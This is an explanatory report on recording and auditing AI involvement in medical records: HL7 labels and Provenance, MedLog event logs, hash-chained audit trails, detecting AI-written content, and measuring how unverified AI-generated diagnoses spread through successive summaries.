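In HL7's example of a routine check-up, the patient's record omits the AI analysis that the clinician reviewed before making a decision, which is the most serious gap for anyone investigating reliance. Before the appointment, an AI system compares the patient's new laboratory results with older results, medications and family history, and produces a temporary analysis that points out abnormalities and may propose actions. The clinician goes through the analysis with the patient, decides what to do, and writes a report with the AI's help. Only this report, which carries the label, enters the patient's record. Its Provenance lists the clinician, the model and version, the settings and the patient data that the AI used.

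The record does not contain the analysis that the clinician read before deciding. If the patient's red blood cell count had been falling slowly for a year and the clinician ordered no further tests, the Provenance might show that the AI had the earlier counts. But nobody could tell whether the analysis omitted the decline or the clinician saw the warning and dismissed it. Running the model again would not settle this, because an LLM can give a different answer to the same prompt.

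HL7 also divides the inputs between two kinds of record. The audit trail can show that the AI searched the patient's full history, while the Provenance lists only the information that the AI "determined was relevant" and used. In the invented case, if the summarising tool had retrieved the normal ECG and disregarded it, the Provenance would omit the ECG, even though an investigator would want to know about it. The list may also be wrong if it comes from the model's own account of what it used. Logging each use of the model could preserve both the retrieved documents and the temporary analysis, but the guide does not define such a log.

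A hospital might reasonably discard the analysis, because it is a working document, and a chart full of superseded AI drafts would be harder to read and would give later tools more unchecked text to summarise. The hospital could avoid both problems by keeping the analysis outside the chart and linking to it from the Provenance record.

### How labels get lost

The label reliably shows whether AI was involved, as HL7 says it does, only if the data conforms to the guide and continues to conform as it moves between systems. The guide also does not specify how software should detect AI involvement. HL7 describes the labels as declarations by the system that produced the data, so a system can't label AI involvement if it has no information about it. For example, when a doctor pastes a chatbot's answer into a note, the EHR has no information indicating that AIAST applies.

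An export can easily omit the Provenance record because, as *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* explains, the record points to the resource but the resource has no pointer back. A hospital that exports a diagnosis by itself sends the AI label, which is part of the resource, but not the Provenance record. The receiving system can request both in the same search, or the sender can store the Provenance record inside the resource.

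Copied text usually loses its label. The label is a code attached to the resource or element, so when a clinician pastes a sentence into a new note, the code is not copied with it.

Converting a record to another format can also remove the AIAST label. The guide does not yet support two older HL7 formats, version 2 messages and CDA documents, which hospitals use for records such as laboratory results and discharge summaries. Those formats have no agreed place for AIAST, so a converter may drop it. A printed or faxed summary shows the label only if the software put it in the visible text.

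How the receiving system treats missing information also matters. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (Shahriyar, Sehili and colleagues, 2026) describes a small registry for chest X-rays that recorded whether independent evidence supported the claim that each image came from a real examination. In a test where this status was lost during export, a permissive import program treated the images as trusted, while a stricter program, which checked each file against a digital fingerprint, listed their status as unknown. This was a laboratory demonstration without any hospital system, but an EHR could likewise treat unlabelled data from elsewhere as of unknown origin.

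Labels that survive can still mislead. In the invented case, the September summary would carry the AIAST label because an AI tool wrote it. But it would carry the same label if a cardiologist had made the diagnosis from an ECG and the AI had only repeated it. The emergency doctor needed to know where the diagnosis came from, and the label shows only how the summary was written.

### Use so far

The clearest account of the guide in routine care is in Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026), a report of a developers' meeting in August. It describes an implementation in Germany by Malte Sussdorff, an engineer at the software company cognovis. Two practices with about ten doctors were using it. The software turns speech into text, replaces identifying details with pseudonyms, and has an LLM suggest structured entries for the chart. A doctor approves the suggestions, and the software saves them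 with a Provenance record attached.

At that time the system did not apply the AIAST label. The ballot version had let developers choose either method, and Sussdorff opened a request during the meeting to add the label. His planned design puts an "AI assisted" marker beside each affected field, and clicking the marker opens the Provenance. He estimated that this would take about an hour of planning with an AI agent and a day of implementation. This suggests that the effort need not be a major obstacle for a small product whose developer controls every part. A hospital that combines tools from several vendors would probably find the work much harder.

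The German system also had to go beyond the guide, which does not cover chains of AI systems. It saves the speech-to-text result as a separate resource with its own Provenance, so that an investigator can distinguish a transcription error from an LLM error. All of this comes from the implementer's own account, which gives no figures on how many AI-written entries have a complete record or how often the doctors open these records.

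HL7 has applied the method to its own guide. In one record, it names GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, as the author of a list of codes in the guide and John Moehrke, one of the guide's contributors, as the list's verifier.

### Detecting AI origin without a label

Most existing records have no label identifying AI content, and HL7 puts detecting such content outside the guide's scope. Experiments on related problems suggest that investigators would struggle to recognise AI output from the content alone.

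Shahriyar and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish genuine chest X-rays from computer-generated ones. They set its threshold to wrongly flag about 5% of genuine images from a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection. It wrongly flagged 110 of 2,297 new genuine X-rays from the same collection (4.8%) and detected 4,677 of 5,000 images (93.5%) from a generator it had not encountered in training.

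The researchers then applied the same threshold to 957 real X-rays from an Indiana University collection. The classifier flagged 568 of them (59.4%) as generated. A second classifier, based on a model for medical images, flagged 152 (15.9%), still three times the intended rate.

Ordinary image compression caused similar errors. After the researchers saved images as JPEG files at a moderate quality setting, the first classifier flagged 820 of 1,000 genuine NIH X-rays. Resetting the threshold for compressed images reduced this to 65, but the classifier then caught only 486 of 1,000 generated images instead of 987. It seems to have relied partly on traces of the image processing used in each collection, which are unrelated to whether an image came from a real patient.

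False alarms on this scale make a positive result nearly worthless when generated images are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 X-rays in an archive are generated. A classifier with the detection rate from the NIH test and the false-alarm rate from Indiana would flag about 9 of the 10, along with about 588 of the 990 genuine ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged images would be generated.

These X-rays were entirely artificial, whereas AI output in a chart is mostly text about real patients. A text detector could still fail for a similar reason. If its developers tuned it on one hospital's notes, it might mistake another hospital's templates for AI writing, especially if that hospital has redesigned them to match an AI scribe's output.

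Clinicians do not seem to detect AI-generated data reliably either. In *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to judge whether cases were real or synthetic. Each case consisted of a visit transcript and the patient's medical history, and an LLM had written the synthetic ones. The clinicians correctly identified 86.4% of synthetic cases (95 of 110 judgments) but only 63.5% of real ones (379 of 597).

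The first figure does not account for false alarms. The clinicians called a case synthetic 313 times and were right 95 times, or 30%. Overall, 67% of their judgments were correct, whereas answering "real" every time would have been correct 84% of the time. The study has some weaknesses, including counts of real and synthetic cases that do not add up to the stated total. Its lead author works for Canvas Medical, whose AI tool the study evaluated, although the company had no obvious interest in this particular result.

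The clinicians' reasons suggest that AI-written notes would be even harder to recognise than synthetic transcripts. The clinicians took interruptions, slang and changes of subject as signs of a real visit, and polished language and perfect turn-taking as signs of a synthetic one. Scribes and careful doctors both remove interruptions and polish the language when they turn a conversation into a note. Some clinicians also noticed fictitious drugs or a mismatch between the patient in the transcript and the one in the chart. Such checks can expose errors in a note, but they don't show that an AI wrote it, because a human could have made the same errors.

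## Logs of each use of an AI model

AI text is hard to recognise afterwards, so the best time to record its origin is while the model is running. *MedLog* (Zitnik Lab, 2026), from a research group at Harvard, proposes an open protocol of the same name for "event-level logging", in which software creates a record each time a person, another program or an automated schedule calls an AI model. The idea comes from syslog, a standard format in which computers and network devices report events to a central server.

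An EHR's access log can show that the AI summary was open on the emergency doctor's screen, and a FHIR Provenance record can identify the model used to create an entry in the chart. A MedLog record could also preserve the model's input and output, even if none of it entered the chart. In HL7's appointment example, a MedLog record would have kept the temporary analysis that the clinician read before deciding.

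### The nine fields

A MedLog record has nine fields. The last column of this table shows example entries for the September chart summary in the invented case.

| Field | What it holds | Example record |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Identifiers, time and protocol version | Run R2, started 15:09:43 |
| Model | The model and its version | Summary tool 4.2, prompt version 17 |
| User | Who or what called the model | Dr B, emergency physician |
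| Target | The patient or task concerned | Patient 0417 |
| Inputs | The data and instructions the model received | Prompt, June discharge summary, medication list, normal ECG |
| Artifacts | Intermediate material | First draft, which mentions the normal ECG |
| Outputs | What the system displayed | "History of atrial fibrillation. No anticoagulant listed." |
| Outcomes | Later events linked to the output | 15:22, anticoagulant ordered |
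| Feedback | The user's response to the output | None |

With this record, an investigator would know that an AI model wrote the diagnosis, which version wrote it and what text appeared on the screen. From the inputs, the investigator could identify the June discharge summary as the likely source. The record would also show that the model was given the normal ECG and that a draft mentioned it, details that a Provenance record might omit.

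The record would contain much less information about checking, because none of its nine fields is reserved for verification. A hospital could store a doctor's approval in the feedback field, but, like a signature, the approval would not show what the doctor had checked. An empty feedback field would not mean that the doctor skipped checking, since a doctor can check a summary without recording it in the software.

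Clinics can also adopt MedLog in part. The MedLog team suggests that those with few resources start with the header, model and outputs fields. In the invented case, these fields would identify the tool that wrote the diagnosis but not the documents it used.

### How messages build up a record

Software cannot write the whole record at once, because the order comes after the summary and the bleed comes nine days later. Zitnik Lab's *MedLog API Specification (0.0.1)*, an early version of the technical rules, therefore defines five kinds of message. One marks the start of a run and records the model, user, target and inputs. The other four add artifacts, content shown to a person, outcomes and feedback. The specification describes the messages as write-once, so a correction would have to be a new message.

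Every message has its own `event_id`. Messages from the same run can share a `run_id`, and a `parent_event_id` names the earlier message that a new one expands on. These identifiers can link the steps of a system that uses several models. Suppose the summary tool in the invented case used one model to search the chart and another to write the summary:

| Time | Message | `event_id` | `run_id` | `parent_event_id` |
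|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:09:40 | Search model starts | E1 | R1 | None |
| 15:09:42 | Artifact: documents found | E2 | R1 | E1 |
| 15:09:43 | Writing model starts | E3 | R2 | E2 |
| 15:09:50 | Artifact: first draft | E4 | R2 | E3 |
| 15:10:00 | Summary shown to Dr B | E5 | R2 | E4 |
| 15:22:00 | Outcome: anticoagulant ordered | E6 | R2 | E5 |

(Real identifiers are long random strings.) An investigator can start from the order and follow the parent identifiers back to the search. The link between the order and the summary needs the most caution, because a person or a software rule has to decide that the two belong together. The MedLog team warns that such links may establish only that one event followed another.

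The specification requires an `event_id` and a time for every message, but not a `run_id` or a parent. Without a `run_id` or a parent, an investigator would have to match messages by time, which is unreliable in an emergency department where many doctors use the same tool at once.

The links also tend to stop at the hospital's own log. That log lists the June discharge summary as an input but doesn't record that an AI tool wrote it. The hospital that discharged the patient in June may also have logged its use of the tool, but the emergency department's software could link to that earlier record only if the record's identifier had come with the summary.

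Logs of separate stages have already helped explain an error much like the one in the invented case. Shah and colleagues describe Hyperscribe, Canvas Medical's AI scribe, which transcribes the audio, picks out clinical instructions, fills in structured details such as diagnosis codes, and turns these into chart entries. When audit logging is on, it stores the prompts, responses and model settings for each of these four stages. One clinician complained that Hyperscribe had recorded a father's psychiatric problems as the patient's own.

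The developers traced this kind of error to the stage that picks out instructions, where the prompt was vague about how to tell speakers apart. They rewrote the prompt and switched to a transcription service with better speaker recognition. Complaints about these errors then fell, although nobody can tell which change helped more. This is the vendor's account of its own product, and its engineers had access that an outside investigator might not get. Even so, Shah and colleagues list contamination between patients' data as one problem whose root cause was still unclear.

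### The four pilots

The MedLog team tried the protocol in four places:

| Place | What the model does | Duration | Patients | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bern | Predicts circulatory and respiratory failure in intensive care | 3 months | 212 | 223,840 |
| Ho Chi Minh City | Detects worsening tetanus from a wearable sensor | Not reported | 15 | 3,406 |
| San Diego | Extracts data for sepsis quality reports | 3 months | 60 | 3,766 |
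| New York | Predicts missed appointments | 8 months | 791,319 | 2,914,264 |

The findings that matter most for clinical decisions came from Bern, where a model called BEACON recalculates each patient's risk every five minutes from bedside measurements and laboratory results. Its logged alarms clustered in the first hour after admission, so the team designed a rule under which the model would abstain early in a patient's stay.

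A more worrying finding concerned lactate, which tends to rise in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. Among predictions made in the eight hours before a patient's circulation failed, when the risk score should have been high, the average score fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the latest lactate result became older. The model seems to have learned that doctors order lactate tests when they are worried, so a long gap since the last test lowered the score. An earlier evaluation found only a minor effect, but it excluded periods with missing lactate or blood pressure data, where the problem is worst.

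A doctor who saw the falling score could easily have concluded that the patient was improving, and an investigator who had only the score might make the same mistake. The Bern log also records the time since each laboratory measurement, so an investigator can see whether a reassuring score depended on old data.

Doctors also ordered laboratory tests more often after alarms, with a lactate test ordered within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms and in 60% of comparison periods without an alarm. After adjusting for the time since the last test, the team estimated that alarms were associated with a 1.84 times higher rate of testing (95% confidence interval 1.29 to 2.62). Doctors may have ordered these tests because of the alarm or because they noticed the same deterioration themselves. The pilot was part of a randomised trial of the alerts, but it logged only the patients whose doctors received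 them.

The San Diego pilot is the only one that used an LLM. The model read patients' notes and answered questions for sepsis reports to the US agency that runs Medicare, and it was needed for 48 of the 60 patients. The system asked the model each question seven times and took the majority answer. On average, 95.4% of the pairs of answers agreed. This agreement measures consistency, not accuracy, because a model can misread a note the same way seven times. The repeated answers are also not independent verification, since they all come from the same model and the same text.

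When asked whether a note indicated that the patient had already left the hospital, the model gave conflicting answers at least once for 36.6% of the patients concerned. A log that kept only the majority answer would have omitted these conflicts.

The New York log was useful because it was large enough to reveal an error in a small group of appointments. Patients missed 58.5% of evening appointments, whereas the model had predicted 31.7%. Evening appointments made up only 0.07% of the predictions, so the error would have been easy to overlook in an overall average. But the pilot concerned scheduling, so it offers little evidence about reliance on AI in clinical decisions.

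The Vietnamese pilot came closest to recording a check. A study clinician assessed the patient after an alert, and 1,105 of the 3,406 records include a clinician's comments on the patient's state or the model's performance. But this clinician was not involved in the patient's care, so the comments can't show that anyone verified an alert before acting on it. The system also created records only when the predicted probability passed 50%, so the log would contain nothing about a deterioration the model missed, even though a missing alert can mislead a doctor as much as a false one.

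None of the pilots logged an AI scribe, a chart summary for a treating doctor or a literature tool. Three of the four used predictive models, and the San Diego pilot's answers went into reports, not treatment decisions. No pilot showed that a treating clinician checked an output against an independent source. The MedLog team lists logging generative and agentic systems (those that carry out several steps on their own) as future work, and acknowledges that MedLog would not capture a chatbot on a doctor's personal phone.

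### Detecting later changes to a log

An investigator also needs to know whether anyone edited the log after the patient was harmed. Software that follows the write-once rule won't change an entry, but an administrator with direct access to the database might still be able to. A hash chain makes such changes detectable.

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can realistically construct other data that has the same hash. In a chain, each entry's hash depends on its own content and on the hash before it:

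hash of entry *n* = H(content of entry *n*, hash of entry *n* − 1)

Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15:10, summary shown: "History of atrial fibrillation" | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 15:22, Dr B orders anticoagulant | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 15:40, Dr B signs note | a93b | 40d2 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 1 to "Possible atrial fibrillation". Its hash becomes, say, e815, but entry 2 still contains 7c1e. If the person also updates entry 2 to contain e815, the hash of entry 2 changes and no longer matches the one in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a mismatch, because entry 3 would contain a hash that no remaining entry has.

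Someone who controls the whole log can evade this check by recalculating every later hash or by removing the last entry. These changes are detectable only if someone else has kept a copy of the latest hash, 40d2.

One way to keep copies elsewhere is a ledger shared between institutions. In *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, Alu and Oluwadare (2026) propose one for a system that answers clinical questions from a curated medical library. The log would record the question, the patient data the system accessed, the documents it retrieved and the passages behind each claim. Authorised institutions would run the ledger together, and it would hold only a hash of each log entry. The clinical data would stay in the hospital's storage.

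Alu and Oluwadare's system is a design proposal that they state they have not built or tested. Their paper reports no clinical trial, and its "clinical simulation" is a written walk-through of a sepsis case. They expect the ledger to add less than a second of delay, but they have not measured the delay.

The design would also store the patient data elements in the log as hashes, to protect privacy. This protection is weaker when the data are predictable, because anyone with a list of common diagnoses could hash each one and look for a match, unless the system mixed a secret key into the calculation. Hashing also makes the log less useful to an investigator, who can use a hash to confirm a surviving copy of the data but can't recover the data from the hash.

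A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the practice's software had recorded "verified by Dr A" for every signed note in March, the chain would preserve that claim whether or not it was true. The chain also does not reveal events that were never logged. If the emergency doctor had consulted a chatbot at 15:15 without a log entry being made, entries 1 and 2 would still pass the chain's check.

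Entries can also be missing for innocent reasons. The MedLog team recommends writing records in the background so that logging never delays an alert or treatment. This is the right priority for patients, but care can then continue as normal while logging fails, so hospitals would need another way to notice missing entries.

### What to keep and who may see it

The MedLog team expects a hospital to produce gigabytes to terabytes of records a day. The amount depends heavily on how often a model runs. Bern produced about 1,056 records per patient, while New York produced fewer than four. LLM tools could add many more records, because one question from a doctor may trigger many searches and model calls.

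The team suggests that hospitals log everything during pilots and after major model updates, then switch to sampling or to logging only risky events. Sampling suits the kind of monitoring the pilots did but works poorly for investigating one patient's case. If a hospital kept one record in ten, it would probably not have the record of the September summary. Logging only risky events would not necessarily help, because a routine chart summary doesn't look risky when it is produced. The team acknowledges that such selection favours cases that already look unusual and could miss slow-onset failures or long-term automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

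Tiered retention, in which a hospital keeps brief records for a long time and deletes detailed traces sooner, is more promising. Its value to an investigator depends on what the hospital classes as detail. In the invented case, the scribe's record from March would have had to be kept until the bleed in September. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every call's identifiers, model version, list of inputs and final output for as long as the chart is kept, and to delete only the bulkier intermediate material early.

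Logs can also save space by pointing to data instead of copying it. In Bern, the records pointed to cells in the hospital's database, which meant fewer copies of sensitive data. However, a pointer is useless once the hospital deletes the source, and a pointer to a chart entry may lead to a corrected version unless the database keeps the version the model received.

The MedLog proposal would protect privacy with the measures hospitals already use for EHRs, including encryption, role-based access and a record of who reads the log. Each health system would keep control of its full records and share only de-identified or combined results, where the rules allow. Those results are enough to compare a model's performance across hospitals, but not to trace the false diagnosis from the practice to the June hospital and then to the emergency department, which would require identifiable records from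 all three.

The log would also record clinicians' behaviour in detail. In Vietnam, it recorded whether the clinician handled or ignored each alert. A safety team could use this to find out why people ignore a tool's warnings, but a manager could use it to rank doctors. The MedLog team suggests presenting the log as an aid to learning and giving clinicians a strong role in its governance. The team also calls for rules on access to detailed records, which would probably reassure staff more than the way the log is presented.

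Surveillance could also make the evidence worse. The MedLog team warns that people may try to improve a logged measure instead of patients' outcomes. If a hospital penalised doctors for unreviewed AI output, some might click "reviewed" more often without reviewing more of it, and investigators would have even less reason to trust those clicks.

Vendors may object to logging because someone with enough logged prompts and answers could imitate a proprietary model, reconstruct its hidden instructions or work out whether particular data were used to train it. The MedLog team proposes technical safeguards and agreements that forbid reverse engineering. Restricting detailed traces to a few authorised people would also reduce these risks, but an outside expert investigating a patient's injury would need access too.

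A hospital can start logging without the vendor's cooperation by placing software at the gateway through which its systems call the model. The software records each request and answer, but not any steps the vendor's servers carry out in between. In the invented case, the hospital would have the documents it sent and the summary it received, but not the draft that still mentioned the normal ECG.

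## Counting the unverified AI steps behind a statement

With complete logs, an investigator could trace the false diagnosis from the September summary back to the March consultation. The number of AI steps between them roughly measures how far the statement has moved from anything a person saw, heard or measured. "Provenance depth" is a convenient name for this number, but the term has no settled definition. Researchers who study the memory of AI agents already represent statements and their sources as a graph, and a definition for clinical records can start from that graph.

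### A working definition

In the graph, each statement is a point, and an arrow leads to it from every source it derives from. Its provenance depth, D, follows from these rules:

- A primary observation has D = 0.
- A statement produced by an AI system has D = 1 + the greatest D among its sources.
- A statement that a person copies keeps the D of its source.

Unverified depth, U, follows the same rules but returns to 0 whenever someone independently verifies the statement. A statement with no path back to a primary observation is unsupported and gets no number, because scoring it 0 would equate it with a laboratory result.

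The table applies the rules to the diagnosis of atrial fibrillation in the invented case. The last column shows a different, hypothetical patient, who really had the condition and whose doctor checked the scribe's line against an ECG before signing.

| Where the diagnosis appears | D | U | U if the doctor had verified a true diagnosis in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| March scribe note | 1 | 1 | 0 |
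| June discharge summary | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| September chart summary | 3 | 3 | 2 |

The doctor's signature in March does not reset the count, because the doctor did not compare the diagnosis with any other source. For the second patient, the September summary still has an unverified depth of 2, because two tools have handled the diagnosis since the check. Either tool could have recorded a single past episode as a continuing condition.

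If the emergency doctor types "atrial fibrillation" into a new note, the diagnosis there also has a depth of 3, because retyping neither adds nor removes an AI step.

To reset U, a check has to use a source outside the chain, so comparing the June summary with the March note would not count. A check also counts only for decisions made after it. If the practice reviews the diagnosis in October, the unverified depth of the statement the emergency doctor acted on in September does not change.

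Taking the greatest depth among the sources is a cautious choice. Suppose the September tool had read both the March note and the June summary. The longest route back to the patient's question would have three AI steps and the shortest would have two. The longest route better shows how many steps could have introduced an error, but it can make a well-supported statement look far removed from its evidence. A summary that took the diagnosis from both a new ECG and an old AI summary would get a depth of 3, even if the ECG alone was enough to establish the diagnosis. Software could reasonably store the shortest route as well, so that the doctor would know an ECG was one step away.

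Depth can grow quickly when a tool keeps a running summary. *ReLMem* (2026), a paper on models that read patients' records over time, includes a comparison method in which an LLM writes each new summary from only the previous summary and the latest visit. After ten visits, the same sentence could contain a surviving fact from the first visit, with a depth of 10, and a fact from the latest visit, with a depth of 1.

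A case from London shows why a check has to be tied to a particular version of a text. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to diabetic eye screening, presumably because of an AI-generated summary in his record. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, probable angina and a set of medicines. It dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, and it named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City".

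An NHS representative told Nolan that a staff member had spotted the mistake and was working on a corrected version, but got distracted and saved the original. A log entry that staff had reviewed the summary would have been true, but it should not have reset the unverified depth of the version that stayed in the record. The diabetes diagnosis probably shouldn't be given a depth at all, because the patient and several other medical records contradicted it and there is no sign that it came from an observation.

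### Repeated statements with one ancestor

Documents may agree only because they share an ancestor. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a claim through five summaries need not create five sources, and it gives a simple way to test for shared ancestors. A record with no parents is its own root, and any other record has all the roots of its parents. In the invented case, all three documents have the same single root, the patient's question in March.

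He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, call this problem false corroboration. They count two statements as independent only if each has at least one recognised root and they have no roots in common. Requiring at least one recognised root prevents two invented statements from corroborating each other.

This test is strict. A summary that used both the patient's question and a later ECG would not count as independent of the March note, because the summary and the note share the question, even though the ECG is new evidence. In such cases it makes more sense to count each distinct observation once, however many reports repeat it, as Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*.

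Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a doctor thinks the patient has a 10% chance of atrial fibrillation before opening the chart, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that a record of the condition is five times as likely in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. By Bayes' rule, each independent record multiplies the odds by five:

- One record: odds of 5 to 9, or a probability of 36%.
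- Three independent records: odds of 125 to 9, or a probability of 93%.

Three copies of one record justify only a 36% probability for the diagnosis. A doctor who treats the copies as independent evidence would be nearly certain of a diagnosis that is probably wrong.

In experiments by the economists Enke and Zimmermann, cited in Bara's *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), participants systematically counted information from a common source more than once. Language models can make the same mistake, even when the sources are marked. Huang and colleagues gave two small LLMs artificial yes-or-no questions, with reports that identified which earlier report they repeated. After eight repetitions, models with ordinary training for the task had shifted their answers by about one unit of log-odds on average, equivalent to moving from 50% to 73%. Extra training that penalised such shifts cut them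 by about 90%. A tool that reads real charts would usually have no such links between reports to learn from.

A second reading of the same source can still be useful. If another tool had processed the March recording instead of the March note, it might have reported that the patient was only wondering. Bara proves that readings of one source, however many, can't together contain more information about the truth than the source itself. Extra readings add less if the tools tend to make the same mistakes, which is likely when they run on the same model. In Bara's experiments with an LLM, errors in repeated readings of the same document had a correlation of 0.719.

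For equally accurate readings with correlation *r* between their errors, a standard formula gives the number of independent readings that *n* of them are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + *r*(*n* − 1))

With *r* = 0.719, three readings are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and no number of readings is ever worth more than about 1.4.

Bara also measured the false confidence that results from ignoring shared sources. The LLM wrote reports on synthetic documents, and a program calculated a range for the true value by combining the reports as if they were independent. With one report, the range contained the true value 94.0% of the time. With 32 reports on the same evidence, it contained the true value only 26.3% of the time, because the range was far too narrow. The problem disappeared when Bara kept the number of reports fixed and raised the number of separate sources to 16.

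An investigator can't tell from the wording whether statements came from the same source. Bara tested a program that groups similar reports to remove duplicates. Changing how the reports were written altered the average number of groups by 1.425, while a fourfold change in the number of real sources altered it by 0.040. In a chart, two cardiologists who each read a different ECG might use the same stock phrase, and an AI tool might completely reword a scribe's sentence.

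### How an unsupported diagnosis spreads

The best clinical evidence on what carries over from one AI-written document to the next is still the experiment by Liu and colleagues. One LLM added an unconfirmed diagnosis to a note, and another summarised the record. The main summarising model passed on 24.6% of related diagnoses and 16.1% of unrelated ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An LLM counted the diagnoses passed on, and a clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries agreed with it on 22.

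The rates depend heavily on how the diagnosis is added to the note. When a different LLM wrote the additions, the same summarising model repeated only 10.2% and 8.3% of them. Liu and colleagues suspect length explains this, since the second LLM typically added five or six words and the first added 16. According to the clinician, most of the ten additions that were not true overcalls were reasonable given the record, so the 24.6% includes some possibilities a doctor might have raised anyway.

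Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the problem, because scores for accuracy, coverage and similarity to the clinician's summary barely changed when the false possibility was present. One extra line has little effect on the score of a whole document, even if that line leads to a needless test.

The 24.6% figure can illustrate what happens over several steps, if each summary has the same chance of repeating the diagnosis and the chances are independent:

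- In a chain, where each summary draws only on the one before, the diagnosis survives two steps with probability 0.246² = 0.061, or about 6%.
- In five separate summaries of the same altered record, it appears at least once with probability 1 − 0.754⁵ = 0.756, or about 76%.

So a long chain may be less dangerous than a single bad note that many tools use. Each of the five separate summaries is only one AI step from the note, so depth alone would not show how widely the diagnosis had spread.

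Both results are probably wrong in real charts because the steps are not independent. A diagnosis is more prominent in a short discharge summary than in a long record, which should help it survive the next step, so 6% may be too low. The 76% is probably too high, because a model that leaves out a diagnosis once is likely to leave it out again. If the model always made the same choice for a given record, the figure for five summaries would remain 24.6%.

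The finding that summaries kept the diagnosis as a possibility also needs qualifying, because Liu and colleagues had told the summarising models to hedge in the same way as the notes. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, used simpler instructions to test whether rewriting preserves certainty. Most of their five models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make a statement more certain as to make it less certain. Claude 4.5 (H) raised the certainty of 20% of sentences from radiology reports after one paraphrase and 40% after five. Instructions about certainty reduced such changes but didn't eliminate them.

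An LLM judged the certainty in that study, and the human annotators used to validate its judgments agreed only weakly with one another, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the increase over repeated paraphrases is a good reason not to assume that "possible atrial fibrillation" will still be "possible" after several steps, especially if the hospital has never seen the tool's instructions.

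Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI text does harm when nobody has deliberately added an error. They inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the same 300 records, so that the summaries made up 5% to 50% of the text. For comparison, they inserted equal amounts of copied human text or boilerplate. When AI summaries made up half the record, the main model's hospital courses scored 0.47 points lower for accuracy on a five-point scale than when random copied passages did. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the model, but all seven models they tested wrote hospital courses less similar to the clinicians' own.

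The content selected for the AI summaries, which then had extra influence on the next document, is a more likely cause than the style of AI writing. When an LLM reworded the copied notes without changing their content, the summaries were about as good as with the original wording. The LLM that wrote the inserted summaries was never given the earlier insertions, so the experiment covers only two AI steps. Liu and colleagues leave the build-up over many rounds to future work.

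### Retraining on AI-written records

AI text in medical records can also cause harm when developers train new models on those records. He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme version of this in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*. They trained a model on real clinical data, used it to generate synthetic data, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on the synthetic data alone. They repeated this process over several generations.

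Quality fell steeply over successive generations. A model that wrote chest X-ray reports initially reported no acute findings despite a serious abnormality in 13.3% of cases, rising to 40.3% after four generations. Two physicians who edited AI-written discharge summaries until they were clinically acceptable had to change 56.8% of the content from the model trained on real summaries and an average of 87.6% from the last two generations.

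These results do not show what happens when a tool summarises an earlier AI summary. In the invented case, the models stay the same and the false diagnosis affects one patient, whose records staff could correct. Retraining changes the model, so it can affect every patient, including those whose charts contain no earlier AI text. Provenance depth does not measure this effect, because a scribe built on a degraded model would still produce notes with a depth of 1.

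The experiment probably overstates the danger for models in development today. Developers would have to train only on unedited AI output to match its conditions, and adding real data reduced the decline in the study. One of the models, GPT-2, is very small and old. The paper's figures for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, also conflict. Detection falls from 82% to 30% in one analysis, but in another the final model reports the condition in 95.2% of images. The general decline is more believable than the individual numbers. To add real data, though, developers need to know which records people wrote, which requires the same provenance information an investigator needs.

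### What the count leaves out

A statement with a depth of 6 can be more reliable than one with a depth of 1, because depth counts steps and doesn't measure the risk of error. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, had LLMs pass on a message of twelve invented, non-medical facts, each given only the previous model's version. A strong model preserved at least 97.3% of the facts after six steps in every format. A much smaller model preserved between 61.2% and 81.7% after six steps, and in one format it had already lost almost a quarter after the first step.

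Information loss depends on the task as well as the model. Zeng told the models to pass on every fact, while a clinical summary must leave most facts out. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that when LLMs repeatedly translated a text, distortion grew with the length and complexity of the chain. Zeng suggests that large losses occur when a step transforms the content or the model is weak. Clinical summarising transforms the content, so the strong model's near-perfect result may not carry over.

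Accurate copying doesn't help if the statement is already wrong. In chains with the small model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a false one halfway through, and the false name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. In the invented case, the error occurs at the first step, and the later tools copy it accurately. A hospital that flagged only statements with a depth of 3 or more would have missed the March note.

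The number also depends on what counts as one step. The table treats the scribe as a single step, although many scribes use one model to transcribe speech and another to write the note. If the practice counted the two models separately, its note would have a depth of 2. Hospitals would have to agree on how to count steps before they could compare depths.

A bigger practical obstacle is that the count requires provenance for each statement, not just each document. In the September log, the tool's first draft mentioned both the normal ECG and the history of atrial fibrillation. The line about the ECG has a depth of 1 if the tool took it directly from the recording, and the line about atrial fibrillation has a depth of 3. A system that recorded only which documents the tool had received would give both lines the same number.

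Missing links usually make the count too low. If the emergency department did not know that an AI tool wrote the June summary, its software might treat the diagnosis in it as a doctor's own finding and give the September summary a depth of 1. A calculated depth should therefore be given as a minimum, such as "at least 1", unless the whole chain is known.

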